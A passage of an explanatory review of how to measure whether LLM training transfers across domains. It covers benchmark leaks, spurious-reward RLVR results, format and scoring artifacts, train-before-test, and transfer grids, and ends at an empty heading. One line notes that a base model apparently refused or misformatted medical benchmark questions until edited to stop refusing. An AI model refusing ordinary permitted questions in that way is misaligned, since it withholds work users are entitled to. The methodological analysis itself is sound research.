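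Smaller gaps are hard to interpret. On whole questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved four of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and five of the 30 from AIME 2025, which looks like no leak. But when Wu and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per question, it scored 18.3 percent on AIME 2024 and 6.9 percent on AIME 2025. The cut-off questions are more revealing. Given only the first 40 percent of each question, Qwen still answered four correctly from AIME 2024 but none from AIME 2025.

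### Training with random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that training can raise a model's score even when it teaches the model nothing about the subject. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with RLVR, but in most of the runs they replaced the correct marking with something worse. The model started at 49.4 percent on MATH-500 and improved as follows:

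| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with even odds | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, yet they improved the Qwen model's score by almost three quarters as much as correct rewards did. They rarely helped Llama or OLMo models. On AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

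Wu and colleagues repeated the main experiment, with similar results, and argue that the training led Qwen to retrieve answers it had memorised. To test this, they needed problems that Qwen could not have seen. Their RandomCalculation program builds arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes, with between 1 and 20 operations. A typical problem is

$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2$$

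and the answer is 8586.00036544592. They trained on 700 problems and tested on another 300. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and ended up with a higher average score than the starting model got by taking the best of 16 attempts at each problem. Random rewards made training unstable and gave small gains at best, which faded when the problems had ten steps instead of five. When Wu and colleagues rewarded wrong answers and penalised right ones, performance collapsed.

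These scores are not percentages correct. Because models rarely get every decimal place right, Wu and colleagues gave partial credit:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the correct one, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the example above, a model that ignored the complicated middle term and answered 8586 would score 0.9998, and an answer of 8500 would score 0.495. So a model could raise its score a lot by learning to approximate.

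RandomCalculation is new, but it also tests long calculations rather than the wide range of school mathematics in MATH-500. Random rewards might help only with problems that the model can already nearly solve.

### Why random rewards might help

GRPO, the RLVR method in these experiments, compares each answer's reward with the average for that question. It makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If the rewards are random, GRPO is equally likely to raise or lower each answer's probability, so on average nothing should change.

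But GRPO usually also has a clipping rule that limits how far one update can move the probability of each word. Once the probability is 20 percent above its old value, further upward pushes have no effect, and the same is true of downward pushes once it is 20 percent below. Wu and colleagues show how this can favour words that were already likely. If a word's old probability was 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and pushes in the two directions roughly balance. If the old probability was 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping then blocks some downward pushes but no upward ones, so the word tends to become even more likely.

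On this account, random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. Wu and colleagues think this is mainly memorised answers. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues also adopt the clipping explanation, but they emphasise the model's habit of writing Python code while solving a problem, without running it. The share of Qwen's answers that contained code rose from 65 percent to over 90 percent during training with random rewards.

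The figures in the original version of *Spurious Rewards* allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain came from a switch to code. Before training, 65 percent of answers contained code. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time and the rest 28 percent, for an overall score of 49.4 percent. If every answer had contained code and nothing else had changed, the score would have risen 11.5 points to 60.9 percent. The actual gain was 21.4 points, so the switch explains at most about half of it, unless the answers with code also became more accurate.

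Chen, Li and colleagues dispute the role of clipping in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). They trained the same Qwen model several times with random rewards. Its score often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of words, which they calculate is too few to matter much.

They also argue that leaked questions do not fully explain the effect, because random rewards helped a Llama model that had learned from a stronger model's answers. But they note that both the Llama base model and the stronger model show signs of having seen MATH-500, so the result shows that the effect is not unique to Qwen but does not rule out memorisation. A smaller Qwen-Math model, which may also have seen the test, improved much less, so a leak alone does not seem to be enough.

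Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If $n$ of a group of $G$ answers are correct, correct rewards would give the correct answers a total push of $n(G-n)/G$, and random rewards lose all of that push on average. With 16 answers, the expected loss is 3 if 12 are correct and 4 if 8 are correct. The smaller loss can help explain why training is steadier for a strong model, but not why its score goes up, because the expected push that remains is zero in both cases.

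The training method also matters. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards can move performance considerably in either direction under GRPO but leave it flat under some other reinforcement learning methods. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu point to a simpler problem, that the starting scores in such studies can be too low. Wu and colleagues got 72.2 percent from the untrained Qwen model just by leaving out the standard chat formatting, slightly more than the 70.8 percent Shao and colleagues' model reached after training with random rewards.

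The best evidence that random rewards can help without a leak comes from a different group. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, trained models on logic puzzles and tested them on KOR-Bench, including its questions about newly defined mathematical symbols. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama3.1-8B could complete any of these questions from a cut-off version. The instruction-following version of Llama was used for training. The scores on the new symbols were:

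| | Before training | After random rewards | After correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |

*Mirage or Method?* attributes this to how well the model's existing abilities match the task, measured by how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. On ciphers, where both models were weak, correct rewards helped but random ones did not. Answer format may also have played a part, since Qwen gained 10 points on the new symbols when it was rewarded only for the form of its answers.

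This experiment is relevant to measuring transfer because the models were trained on one set of tasks and tested on others. About half of each model's gain on the new symbols also appeared with random rewards. A researcher who trained only with correct rewards might have credited the whole gain to better logic. In the contract-law example, she could train a second copy of the model on the same maths problems with random rewards. If the copy's law score rises just as much, the first model's rise is not evidence that it learned anything from the correct maths answers.

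Researchers have since looked for memorised answers inside the model. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 128 MATH-500 questions that Qwen answered correctly only after training with uninformative or incorrect rewards. A detector flagged 79 of them as likely cases of recall, but none of the 30 AIME 2025 questions or 100 LiveMathBench questions they tried. When they weakened 50 of the internal units involved, 19 of the 128 answers became wrong again.

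This is good evidence that recall contributes to the gain, but 109 of the 128 new correct answers stayed correct under the intervention. Either most of them did not depend on recall or the intervention suppressed it only partly. Yan and colleagues also treat a change from wrong to right as a sign that a question had leaked, which is doubtful. They apply this to MinervaMath, even though Qwen could finish almost none of its cut-off questions. The starting model also already scored 78 percent on the MATH-500 questions they classed as leaked for another experiment.

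*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) lists three competing explanations of the random-reward results and leaves open which is correct. Qwen2.5 had clearly memorised much of MATH-500, which probably accounts for some of its gain. But the KOR-Bench results show that random rewards can also help when there is no sign of a leak.

### Training on near-copies of a test

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how training a model on reworded test questions affects its score. They split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on either exact copies or reworded versions (semantic duplicates) of the questions in one half, with worked answers written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested Olmo 3 on the original questions from both halves and on a related control benchmark.

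The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For ZebraLogic and MuSR (a set of mystery stories), it shows one of the several kinds of semantic duplicate that the researchers tried.

| Benchmark | Training material | Half with copies in training | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
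| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on both halves, so it had not just memorised particular answers. Its score on the control, another set of mysteries called TrueDetective, stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization because the gain extends to new questions from the same benchmark but not to a related benchmark.

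The MuSR result is a convincing warning about benchmark scores, but it is less clear that semantic duplication caused the gain on the other half of the questions. For those questions, the training material was practice on other MuSR mysteries, with good worked answers. Spiesberger and colleagues tried to rule out similarity alone as the cause by training on the texts in Olmo 3's data that were closest to MuSR, which barely changed the score. But they had found nothing resembling a MuSR problem in that data, so even the closest texts were not very similar. A better comparison would have used newly invented MuSR-style mysteries that did not copy any test question.

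The flat score on the control is also weak evidence. Olmo 3 scored 28 percent on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24 percent, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement.

ZebraLogic has other problems. Its control, ARC-Challenge, consists of science questions, so there was little reason to expect better logic to raise the score. About half the benchmark was already in Olmo 3's training data, so the model had probably seen many of the questions in the supposedly unseen half. Semantic duplicates hardly helped, and one heavily altered version lowered the scores on both halves by more than 8 points.

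On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised the score on the other half by 7.2 points, but they raised the score on the control, HumanEval, by 11.7. This doesn't fit the definition of shallow generalization. The evidence for the control's gain is also stronger. If the scores are treated as independent, that gain is about 2.2 times its standard error (a measure of how much a result is likely to vary by chance), compared with only 1.5 times for the gain on the other half of MBPP.

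HumanEval and MBPP both test whether a model can write short Python functions, so practice on one could easily help with the other. The model may have become better at writing functions, or learned a way of presenting code that suits both tests. Exact copies did not raise HumanEval scores, which is odd if the benefit came just from more Python practice. This is a single comparison, so chance could explain some of the difference.

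Spiesberger and colleagues also trained models on data with fewer duplicates. They estimated that about four in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem, and applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 training examples with duplicates of 125 questions. After ten passes through the data, three models scored between 9.9 and 11.4 points higher on the other half of MuSR than copies trained without duplicates.

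They describe this as a natural rate, but it comes from simple programming tasks. For MuSR, they found a natural rate of zero in the later stages of Olmo 3's training. Much of Olmo 3's 11.4-point gap also appeared because the copy without duplicates fell from 57.4 to 51.0 percent between the fifth and tenth passes. The results for the two Qwen models are stronger, since their advantage was already clear after five passes.

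### Choosing a control benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend a control from the same domain as the target, on which the model scores well above chance. If the target improves and the control doesn't, the gain may be shallow. A researcher can train another copy of the model directly on problems similar to the control's to check that the control score can rise. TrueDetective might have failed this check. ARC-Challenge would be a poor choice even if it passed, because training on science questions could raise its score without improving the model's logic.

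The control should also have enough questions to detect a small gain. The standard error of each TrueDetective score was about 3.3 points, so a real gain of five points could easily have gone unnoticed.

How similar the control should be depends on what the researcher wants to rule out. To detect leaked questions, she needs a control that closely matches the target test. For the contract-law test, lawyers could write new questions after the model's training cutoff, with the same format and subject matter. She could then use a model that predates both sets to check that they are equally hard. If maths training raises the score on the original test by six points but doesn't raise the score on the new one, a leak is a likely explanation.

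If both rise by six points, leaked copies of the original questions are an unlikely cause, but the model may still have practised that style of question. To test for this, she needs a control that requires the same reasoning in a different form, such as finding the clause that prevents a cancellation instead of choosing whether a party may cancel. Leaked questions or practice with one style of question would be less likely to explain a gain on that control.

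## Separating reasoning from familiarity with the test format

A model can choose the right answer but get no credit because the scoring program can't find its choice. Suppose the starting model in the contract-law example chooses correctly on two thirds of the questions, but the program can't find its choice in one answer out of ten. Its score is then 60 percent (0.90 × 66.7). If maths training teaches the model to put its choice where the program can find it, and only one answer in a hundred remains unreadable, the score rises to 66 percent. This would account for the whole six-point gain, even though the model understands contracts no better than before. The same gain would appear on newly written questions, so a search for leaked material would not reveal the cause.

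### How the form of a test changes the score

Each question reaches the model inside a prompt template, the fixed wording and markers that surround it. Changing the template can raise a score considerably, as it did when Wu and colleagues left out Qwen's chat formatting. An unusual template can even reverse a ranking of models. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They excluded another benchmark, Paws-EN, because models that did well elsewhere tended to do badly on it. They attribute this pattern to its unusual template.

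A model's score also depends on the program that extracts its answer. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) tested models on MathQA, a multiple-choice maths benchmark. The extraction program looked for a letter inside a box and, if there was no box, read the first line of the output. A model that worked through the problem and ended with "so the answer is B" would get no credit.

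Length limits can also lower a model's score. Wang and Heckel cut off answers to MATH-500 questions after 3,072 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Hu and colleagues allowed up to 16,192. Training that made a model more concise could raise its score under the tighter limit without changing it under the looser one.

Question format affects a model's performance even when the content stays the same. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested a model on the same facts in several formats during training. The model became competent at completing sentences after 70,000 training steps, at open questions after 85,000 and at multiple choice after 99,000. It became competent at judging whether a statement was true only in a much later stage of training. A true-or-false test at step 100,000 would have suggested that the model lacked facts it could already supply in other formats.

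### Comparing the score with guessing

The quickest check for a format problem is to compare the starting model's score with what guessing would give. On 500 questions with three options each, a model that guesses will usually score between 29 and 37 percent. A score in that range could mean that the model doesn't know the answers or that it doesn't present them properly. A score far below it usually means that the scoring program can't read many of the answers.

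In one such case, Hu and colleagues report that Fino1-8B, a Llama model trained on financial reasoning, scored 1.28 percent on PubMedQA, compared with 3.26 percent for its starting model. PubMedQA asks medical research questions whose answer is yes, no or maybe, so guessing would give about 33 percent. The results table in their appendix lists the scores as 0.128 and 0.326, so the correct figures are almost certainly 12.8 and 32.6 percent. In the same passage, they write that the LegalBench score fell from 6.42 to 4.84 percent, but the table gives 61.1 and 28.7 percent. The figures in the passage look like the scores for another benchmark, TabFact, with the decimal point in the wrong place.

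Even the corrected PubMedQA figures are weak evidence about medical reasoning. The starting model did no better than guessing, and Fino1 did much worse. Hu and colleagues also tested a version of the starting model edited to stop it refusing requests, and it scored 73.2 percent. So the original model probably had much of the necessary ability but refused to answer or answered in the wrong form.

The scoring rule could explain scores this low. In their own training runs, Hu and colleagues gave a point on knowledge questions only if the model's answer matched the correct text. If they scored PubMedQA the same way, "Yes, in most patients" might count as wrong. In a sample of training rewards they checked by hand, 97 percent of those for knowledge questions were right. But other developers trained Fino1, so this check doesn't show that the rule would score Fino1's answers correctly. Reading a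 few dozen of those answers would probably show whether the rule caused the low scores.

The problem affects other models in the same study. Each TabFact question is whether a table supports a statement, so guessing gives about 50 percent. In five of the 18 pairs of models that Hu and colleagues compared, at least one model scored below 30 percent. One model trained on maths and code scored 7.1 percent, compared with 64.2 percent for its starting model. A model could choose the wrong one of two answers 93 percent of the time only if it could tell which was right. Another model, trained on code, scored 76.1 percent, compared with 22.8 percent for its starting model. Taken at face value, the first pair of scores would be strong evidence against transfer and the second would be strong evidence for it.

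The check doesn't work for open-answer questions, where guessing scores close to zero. It can also miss smaller problems, as in the contract-law example, where the starting model scored well above the guessing level. A researcher should therefore also report how many answers the program could read and what share of those were correct. In the contract-law example, the readable share would rise from 90 to 99 percent while accuracy on the readable answers stayed at 66.7 percent. Accuracy on readable answers can still mislead if a model mostly fails to finish the hard questions, because the questions it does finish are easier.

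### Giving every model the same practice

Fixing the scoring program doesn't help if one model has practised a kind of test much more than another. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call such practice "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They distinguish it from training on leaked test questions and don't consider it cheating. A developer who expects people to judge a model by multiple-choice tests may reasonably include multiple-choice questions in its training.

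Familiarity with the test format makes comparisons between models misleading. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, newer models seemed to score higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all the models the same practice before testing them, the advantage disappeared. Some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in larger models also showed up in much smaller ones.

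This method is called train-before-test. Zhang and colleagues applied it on a larger scale, as follows:

1. They took each benchmark's training questions, which are separate from its test questions, and used up to 50,000 of them.
2. They fine-tuned a copy of every model on these questions for five passes, and repeated this with three different learning rates (settings for how much each update changes the model).
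3. They kept the version that did best on a separate set of validation questions.
4. They tested that version on the test questions and ranked the models by score.

With 61 models and 24 benchmarks, this produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. Zhang and colleagues then measured how well the rankings on each pair of benchmarks agreed, using Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{model pairs in the same order} - \text{model pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all model pairs}}$$

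A value of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically, and 0 means that they agree on the order of two models only half the time. The average rose from 0.52 without practice to 0.76 with it, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If we ignore ties, this means that practice halved the average share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in opposite orders, from 24 percent to 12 percent.

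Practice also made the scores easier to summarise. Zhang and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the single number per model that accounts for as much of the variation in scores as possible. That number accounted for 70 percent of the variation without practice and 86 percent with it. Among Qwen models alone, the share rose from 74 to 93 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that much of the remaining variation in scores without practice arises because models have practised different tasks.

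The agreement is much weaker among models of similar size. The 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a very large model will outscore a very small one on most benchmarks. Among models with seven to eight billion parameters, average agreement rose only from 0.19 to 0.28. A transfer study usually compares a model with a further-trained copy of itself, which is the same size, so the 0.76 average is a poor guide to how consistent the study's results will be.

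Another method, which requires no training, is to put worked examples in the prompt. With five examples per question, average agreement was 0.61, more than a third of the way from 0.52 to 0.76. The examples show a model how to answer in the test's format, but they may also show it how to solve the problem.

### Practice without a training set

Many reasoning benchmarks have no training questions, and the choice of substitute training data can change the result. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned copies of a small Qwen maths model on 1,000 examples from four collections, and the copies' MATH-500 scores differed by more than 16 points. A researcher could therefore make the starting model look better or worse by choosing a different collection.

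Wang and Heckel therefore developed a version of train-before-test that uses reinforcement learning and needs almost no known answers. The method first trains the model repeatedly on one question with a known answer, which teaches it what a good response looks like. It then trains the model on the benchmark's test questions without their answers. The model writes 32 responses to each question, and the training algorithm rewards those that give the most common answer. The researcher then tests the model on the same questions.

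Suppose 14 of the 32 responses give the answer 7, and the others give various answers. The algorithm treats 7 as correct and makes responses that reach it more likely. If 7 is wrong, training reinforces the mistake.

The labelled practice can be essential. Wang and Heckel used a medical benchmark in which the model diagnoses one of four conditions from a patient's records. When they skipped the labelled practice, a small Qwen model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93 percent of its responses. It scored 25 percent, the same as guessing, but earned almost the maximum reward because its answers nearly always agreed with each other.

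With both stages and one labelled case for each condition, Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9 percent, below the guessing level, to 42.3 percent. MedGemma, a model built for medicine, rose from 69.4 to 86 percent. If unfamiliarity with the format explains MedGemma's gain, it had lowered the score of even a model far above the guessing level.

Rankings of models on different maths benchmarks also became more consistent after practice. The correlation between rankings on GSM8K, where the model writes out its answer, and MathQA, where it picks an option, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Rankings on GSM8K and GSM-plus-mini, which has a similar format, were already similar before practice. This suggests that format caused much of the disagreement between GSM8K and MathQA, although the two also contain different problems.

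Wang and Heckel then examined models that developers had fine-tuned to reason better. In published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 27 points higher on average than the original model. After every model had the same practice, the difference almost disappeared.

The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models were an exception. They had learned from worked answers written by a much stronger model, and they stayed ahead after practice. This shows that the practice doesn't simply bring every model to the same score.

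The 27-point figure needs some care, because the scores before practice came from other papers and the scores after it came from Wang and Heckel's own tests. Their results for a small Llama model on MATH-500 allow a rough estimate of how much this matters:

| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.6% | 40.5% |
| Version trained with reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 46.3% |
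| Difference (points) | 49.4 | 5.8 |

The trained version's score fell by 3.7 points. Practice should not make a model worse, so the two sets of tests probably used different settings, such as different length limits. The fall accounts for less than a tenth of the narrowing, and the starting model's improvement accounts for the rest. On OlympiadBench, a harder maths benchmark, the trained version's fall accounts for about a fifth of the narrowing.

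Practising on the test questions might also have helped the models with those particular questions. To check this, Wang and Heckel split MATH-500 into two random halves of 250 questions each, let several models practise on one half, and tested them on both. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so the benefit extended to questions the models had not practised on.

### What equal scores after practice mean

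Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task and not from better reasoning. But practice on a benchmark can teach reasoning as well as format. Suppose a starting model scores 43 percent, a fine-tuned version scores 70 percent, and both score 70 percent after practice. At least two explanations fit:

| Why the starting model scored 43% | Could solve before practice | Could solve after practice |
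|---|---|---|
| It presented many right answers badly | 70% | 70% |
| It lacked methods that the practice taught it | 43% | 70% |

In the second case, the fine-tuned version really was better at reasoning, and the starting model caught up. The split-half check doesn't distinguish these cases, because both better formatting and better methods would carry over to the other half of the questions.

Practice could also make a model more consistent. In the example above, if 7 is the right answer, the model is right in 14 of 32 responses, or 44 percent of the time. After practice, it might be right every time. Its average score would rise even though it had learned no new method and its original answers may all have been readable. Much of the benefit of ordinary reinforcement learning may come from this greater consistency, which would explain why practice on majority answers can replace it.

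Some evidence suggests that format was not the only obstacle. Wang and Heckel tried the two stages separately on MATH-500 with a small Qwen model. Training on majority answers helped more than training on the single labelled question, even though repeating one question many times should teach a model most of what it needs to put its answer in the right place. The gain could also have come from the Qwen model recalling leaked MATH-500 answers, which the split-half check wouldn't detect if the model had memorised questions in both halves.

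On the other hand, this kind of practice gives a model only one correct answer and no worked solutions, so the model mostly has to build on what it can already do. The starting models therefore probably didn't learn much new mathematics. The results are good evidence that many fine-tuning methods gave Qwen little beyond what it could get from a short period of practice without answers. They are weaker evidence that the original difference was due only to format.

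The train-before-test method used by Zhang and colleagues is more open to this objection, because their models practised on up to 50,000 questions with correct answers. In the first version of their paper, from 2025, Zhang and colleagues wrote that they aimed to "level the playing field". In the 2026 version, they say that the method compares the models' potential, meaning what they can achieve after adaptation. This is a better description, since learning quickly can give a model high potential.

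Zhang and colleagues also have evidence that practice didn't create the differences between models. They measured how well base models, before any practice, predicted new text from 2025. These rankings agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after practice, with an average tau of 0.78. Something already present in the models therefore predicted how well they would do, but it could be either the ability to learn from practice or the ability to reason without it.

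In the contract-law example, suppose the researcher lets both the starting model and the maths-trained model practise on contract questions, and their scores end up equal. She can conclude that the maths training gave the model nothing lasting that contract practice couldn't also provide. Transfer may still have happened, because the maths-trained model may have been better at contract questions before it practised on any, so she should report the scores from both before and after practice.

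### Training on the format alone

A better way to isolate format is to give the models practice that teaches the form of the test and as little else as possible. The researcher could write several hundred questions with the same template, number of options, answer box and length limit as the contract test, but with very easy content. For example, a question might contain four sentences and ask which one mentions a river. She would train a copy of the starting model and a copy of the maths-trained model on these questions, then give all four models the contract test. The scores might be:

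| | No format practice | Format practice |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 64% |
| Maths-trained model | 66% | 66% |

The maths-trained model leads by six points without format practice but by only two with it. So about four points of the original lead came from learning the format, and the other two need a different explanation. If the lead had stayed at six points, familiarity with the format would be an unlikely cause. If it had disappeared, there would be no evidence of better legal reasoning.

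To check that the practice worked, she would need to confirm that the program could read nearly all the answers afterwards. She should also make sure the easy questions don't teach the models to answer without thinking, which could lower their scores on contracts. One way is to require a short explanation before each answer.

Shao and colleagues did something similar when they rewarded a Qwen model for any boxed answer, which produced nearly half the gain of rewarding correct answers. But the model was still training on maths problems, so the reward could also have strengthened useful habits, such as solving problems step by step. Training on questions about rivers would be much less likely to strengthen those habits.

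Format-only practice also works for tasks that Wang and Heckel's method can't handle. They note that majority voting doesn't suit programming, because many different programs can solve the same problem. Voting doesn't suit legal advice either, since two good letters to a client will rarely match word for word. A researcher could still have a model practise the layout of such a letter on trivial cases before testing it on real ones.

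## Training on one domain and testing on others

Suppose the contract-law researcher has ruled out leaks and format problems, and the contract score still rises by six points after maths training. She can't yet credit mathematical reasoning, because training on physics or spelling might have done the same. To find out, she can train several copies of one starting model, each on a different domain with the same settings and the same amount of training, and give every copy every test. The results form a transfer grid, like this invented one:

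| Training | Maths test | Physics test | Contract test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Maths | 70 | 48 | 66 |
| Physics | 58 | 60 | 65 |
| Contract law | 54 | 43 | 78 |
| Irrelevant material | 54 | 43 | 65 |

The grid is best read one column at a time, because a point on one test isn't worth the same as a point on another. In the contract column, maths training added six points, but irrelevant material added five, so only about one point seems to come from the maths. In the maths column, physics training added eight points, four more than irrelevant material did, which is better evidence of transfer.

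The cells where training and test share a domain (70, 60 and 78) show that each training run worked. If contract training had not improved the contract score, we could conclude very little from its failure to improve the maths score.

Domains with the same number of questions can still get different amounts of training. GRPO compares attempts at the same question, so a question provides no training signal when all the attempts succeed or all fail. Forty thousand questions of suitable difficulty therefore provide much more training than 40,000 that are too easy. For each domain, researchers should report both the number of questions and how often the attempts at a question got different rewards.

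### What happened with working-memory training

Psychologists learned from research on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, why the last row of the grid matters. Jaeggi and colleagues reported in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008) that training working memory improved fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. For 8 to 19 days, people practised a task in which they watched a square move around a screen while listening to letters, and had to notice when the square's position or the letter matched the one a set number of steps earlier. Those who practised for longer gained more on an intelligence test that did not resemble the task.

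The comparison group did no training, so it was a passive control. It accounts for the benefit of taking the test twice, but not for the effects of expecting to improve or getting used to concentrating on a screen. An active control group spends the same time on another activity, so it accounts for more of these effects.

*Working memory training in healthy young adults* cites two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) of training on this kind of task. Au and colleagues found a gain in nonverbal ability of 0.44 standard deviations compared with passive controls but 0.06 compared with active ones. On an IQ scale, those gains are about seven points and one point. Melby-Lervåg and colleagues found a smaller difference, with gains of 0.26 compared with passive controls and 0.15 compared with active ones.

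Melby-Lervåg and colleagues pooled 87 studies of working-memory training. According to the summary in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, people gained about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks like those they had practised, 0.3 on other working-memory tasks, and less than 0.1 on abilities such as arithmetic and reading comprehension.

Psychologists still disagree about how much the type of control matters. Au and colleagues later found no meaningful difference between active and passive control groups across cognitive training. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala reply that this analysis treated overlapping meta-analyses as independent. There is also evidence against far transfer that doesn't depend on this dispute. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* describes an experiment in which participants received 20 sessions of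 memory training, 20 sessions of visual attention training, or no training. Both trained groups got much better at their own task and were still better six months later, but neither improved on anything else, even compared with the untrained group.

### An active control for a language model

A language model has no expectations about its test results, but almost any training might teach it to answer in the right format, work step by step, or finish before the length limit. A passive control is also less useful for a model than for a person, because an untrained copy doesn't remember the first test and retesting it only repeats the starting score.

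*Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects* describes a choice psychologists face between two kinds of control task. A demanding but different activity better matches the two groups' motivation, while an easy version of the trained task keeps the materials the same. Motivation isn't a concern with a model, so the researcher can focus on matching the materials. A format-matched run would use the same template, answer box, length limit, reward rule and number of updates as the maths run, but its questions would not need the skill she is studying. For instance, the model could be given a list of made-up words and have to pick the one that comes third in alphabetical order. The lists should be long enough that the model sometimes fails, or it will learn nothing.

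Sorting words takes care and patience, so this control might teach some reasoning too. A second irrelevant task, such as counting the vowels in a paragraph, would help check this. If both tasks raise the contract score by five points, the cause is probably something common to most training of this sort.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes something close to such a control. Its main experiments used small Qwen base models. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model grading the answers, improved maths and code scores nearly as much as RLVR on maths did. So most of the gain from maths training in that experiment didn't require maths questions. But chat requests are not quite irrelevant, since some may involve calculation and a grading model may favour careful reasoning.

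### Published models and single-domain runs

Comparing published models with their starting models takes less compute than training new ones. Hu and colleagues did this with 18 published models before running their own experiments. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the domains they had been trained on and lost 3.2 points in the others.

However, published models differ in many ways besides their training domain. Three of the 18 came from the same starting model and were trained only on maths. Their maths scores changed by +5.4, +4.3 and −0.6 points, and their scores in other domains by +1.7, −1.3 and −0.3. These differences must be due to something other than the choice of maths, such as the particular problems, the training settings or chance. Many of the other models were trained on a mixture of domains. The selection is also not random, because Hu and colleagues initially considered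 only models with at least ten likes on the website Hugging Face, and models may get likes for doing well on benchmarks.

Their own experiment was better controlled. They used GRPO to train three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40,000 questions each, with one copy trained on maths, one on code and one on a range of other subjects that they call knowledge-intensive reasoning. This table gives the unweighted average change in points over the benchmarks in each domain, calculated from the scores in their appendix. Hu and colleagues' own averages give more weight to benchmarks with more questions.

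| Training | Maths (4 tests) | Code (7 tests) | Knowledge (5 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +2.9 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Code | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Knowledge | +1.7 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that gains spread between maths and code, which share a structured kind of reasoning, but not from either to knowledge tasks. The evidence on knowledge tasks is weak because most of the losses come from FinBench, a finance benchmark. All nine copies they trained from this Qwen model did worse on it than the original, whatever the source domain, and training on irrelevant material might have lowered the score too. Without FinBench, the average effect on knowledge tests is 0.0 for maths training and +0.2 for code training.

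The knowledge run also made the model worse in its own domain. The model did learn something, since its average reward rose by 71 percent during training, but the training questions covered many subjects, while the tests cover medicine, law, finance and reading tables. This row is therefore little help in judging how far the gains from a successful knowledge run would spread. The model gained 1.7 points in maths, and Hu and colleagues suggest this shows that unstructured reasoning contains the elements of structured reasoning, but so small a gain is weak evidence for that conclusion.

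Some averages also hide large differences between benchmarks. Training on code raised scores on the code benchmark BigCodeBench by 14 points but lowered them on HumanEval, another code benchmark, by 12.

The MATH-500 scores are also inconsistent between experiments. In the main experiment, the maths-trained model scored 87.1 percent after one pass through its data. In a follow-up on how longer training changes transfer, it scored 72.6 percent after one pass, below its starting score of 84.2 percent, even though it had improved on the other three maths tests. All six models in the follow-up experiments with Qwen scored between 66 and 73 percent, so the scoring or some other setting had probably changed. The 14.5-point difference between the two one-pass scores is five times the largest effect in the table.

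Hu and colleagues repeated the maths training with a Llama model, which gained 6.5 points in maths and 1.4 points elsewhere. The Qwen model had lost 1.8 points elsewhere by their weighting. A transfer study is meant to detect this difference between improving and getting worse outside the training domain, but they describe the two results as consistent because the change in maths scores exceeded the change elsewhere by about five points both times.

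### Larger gains from base models

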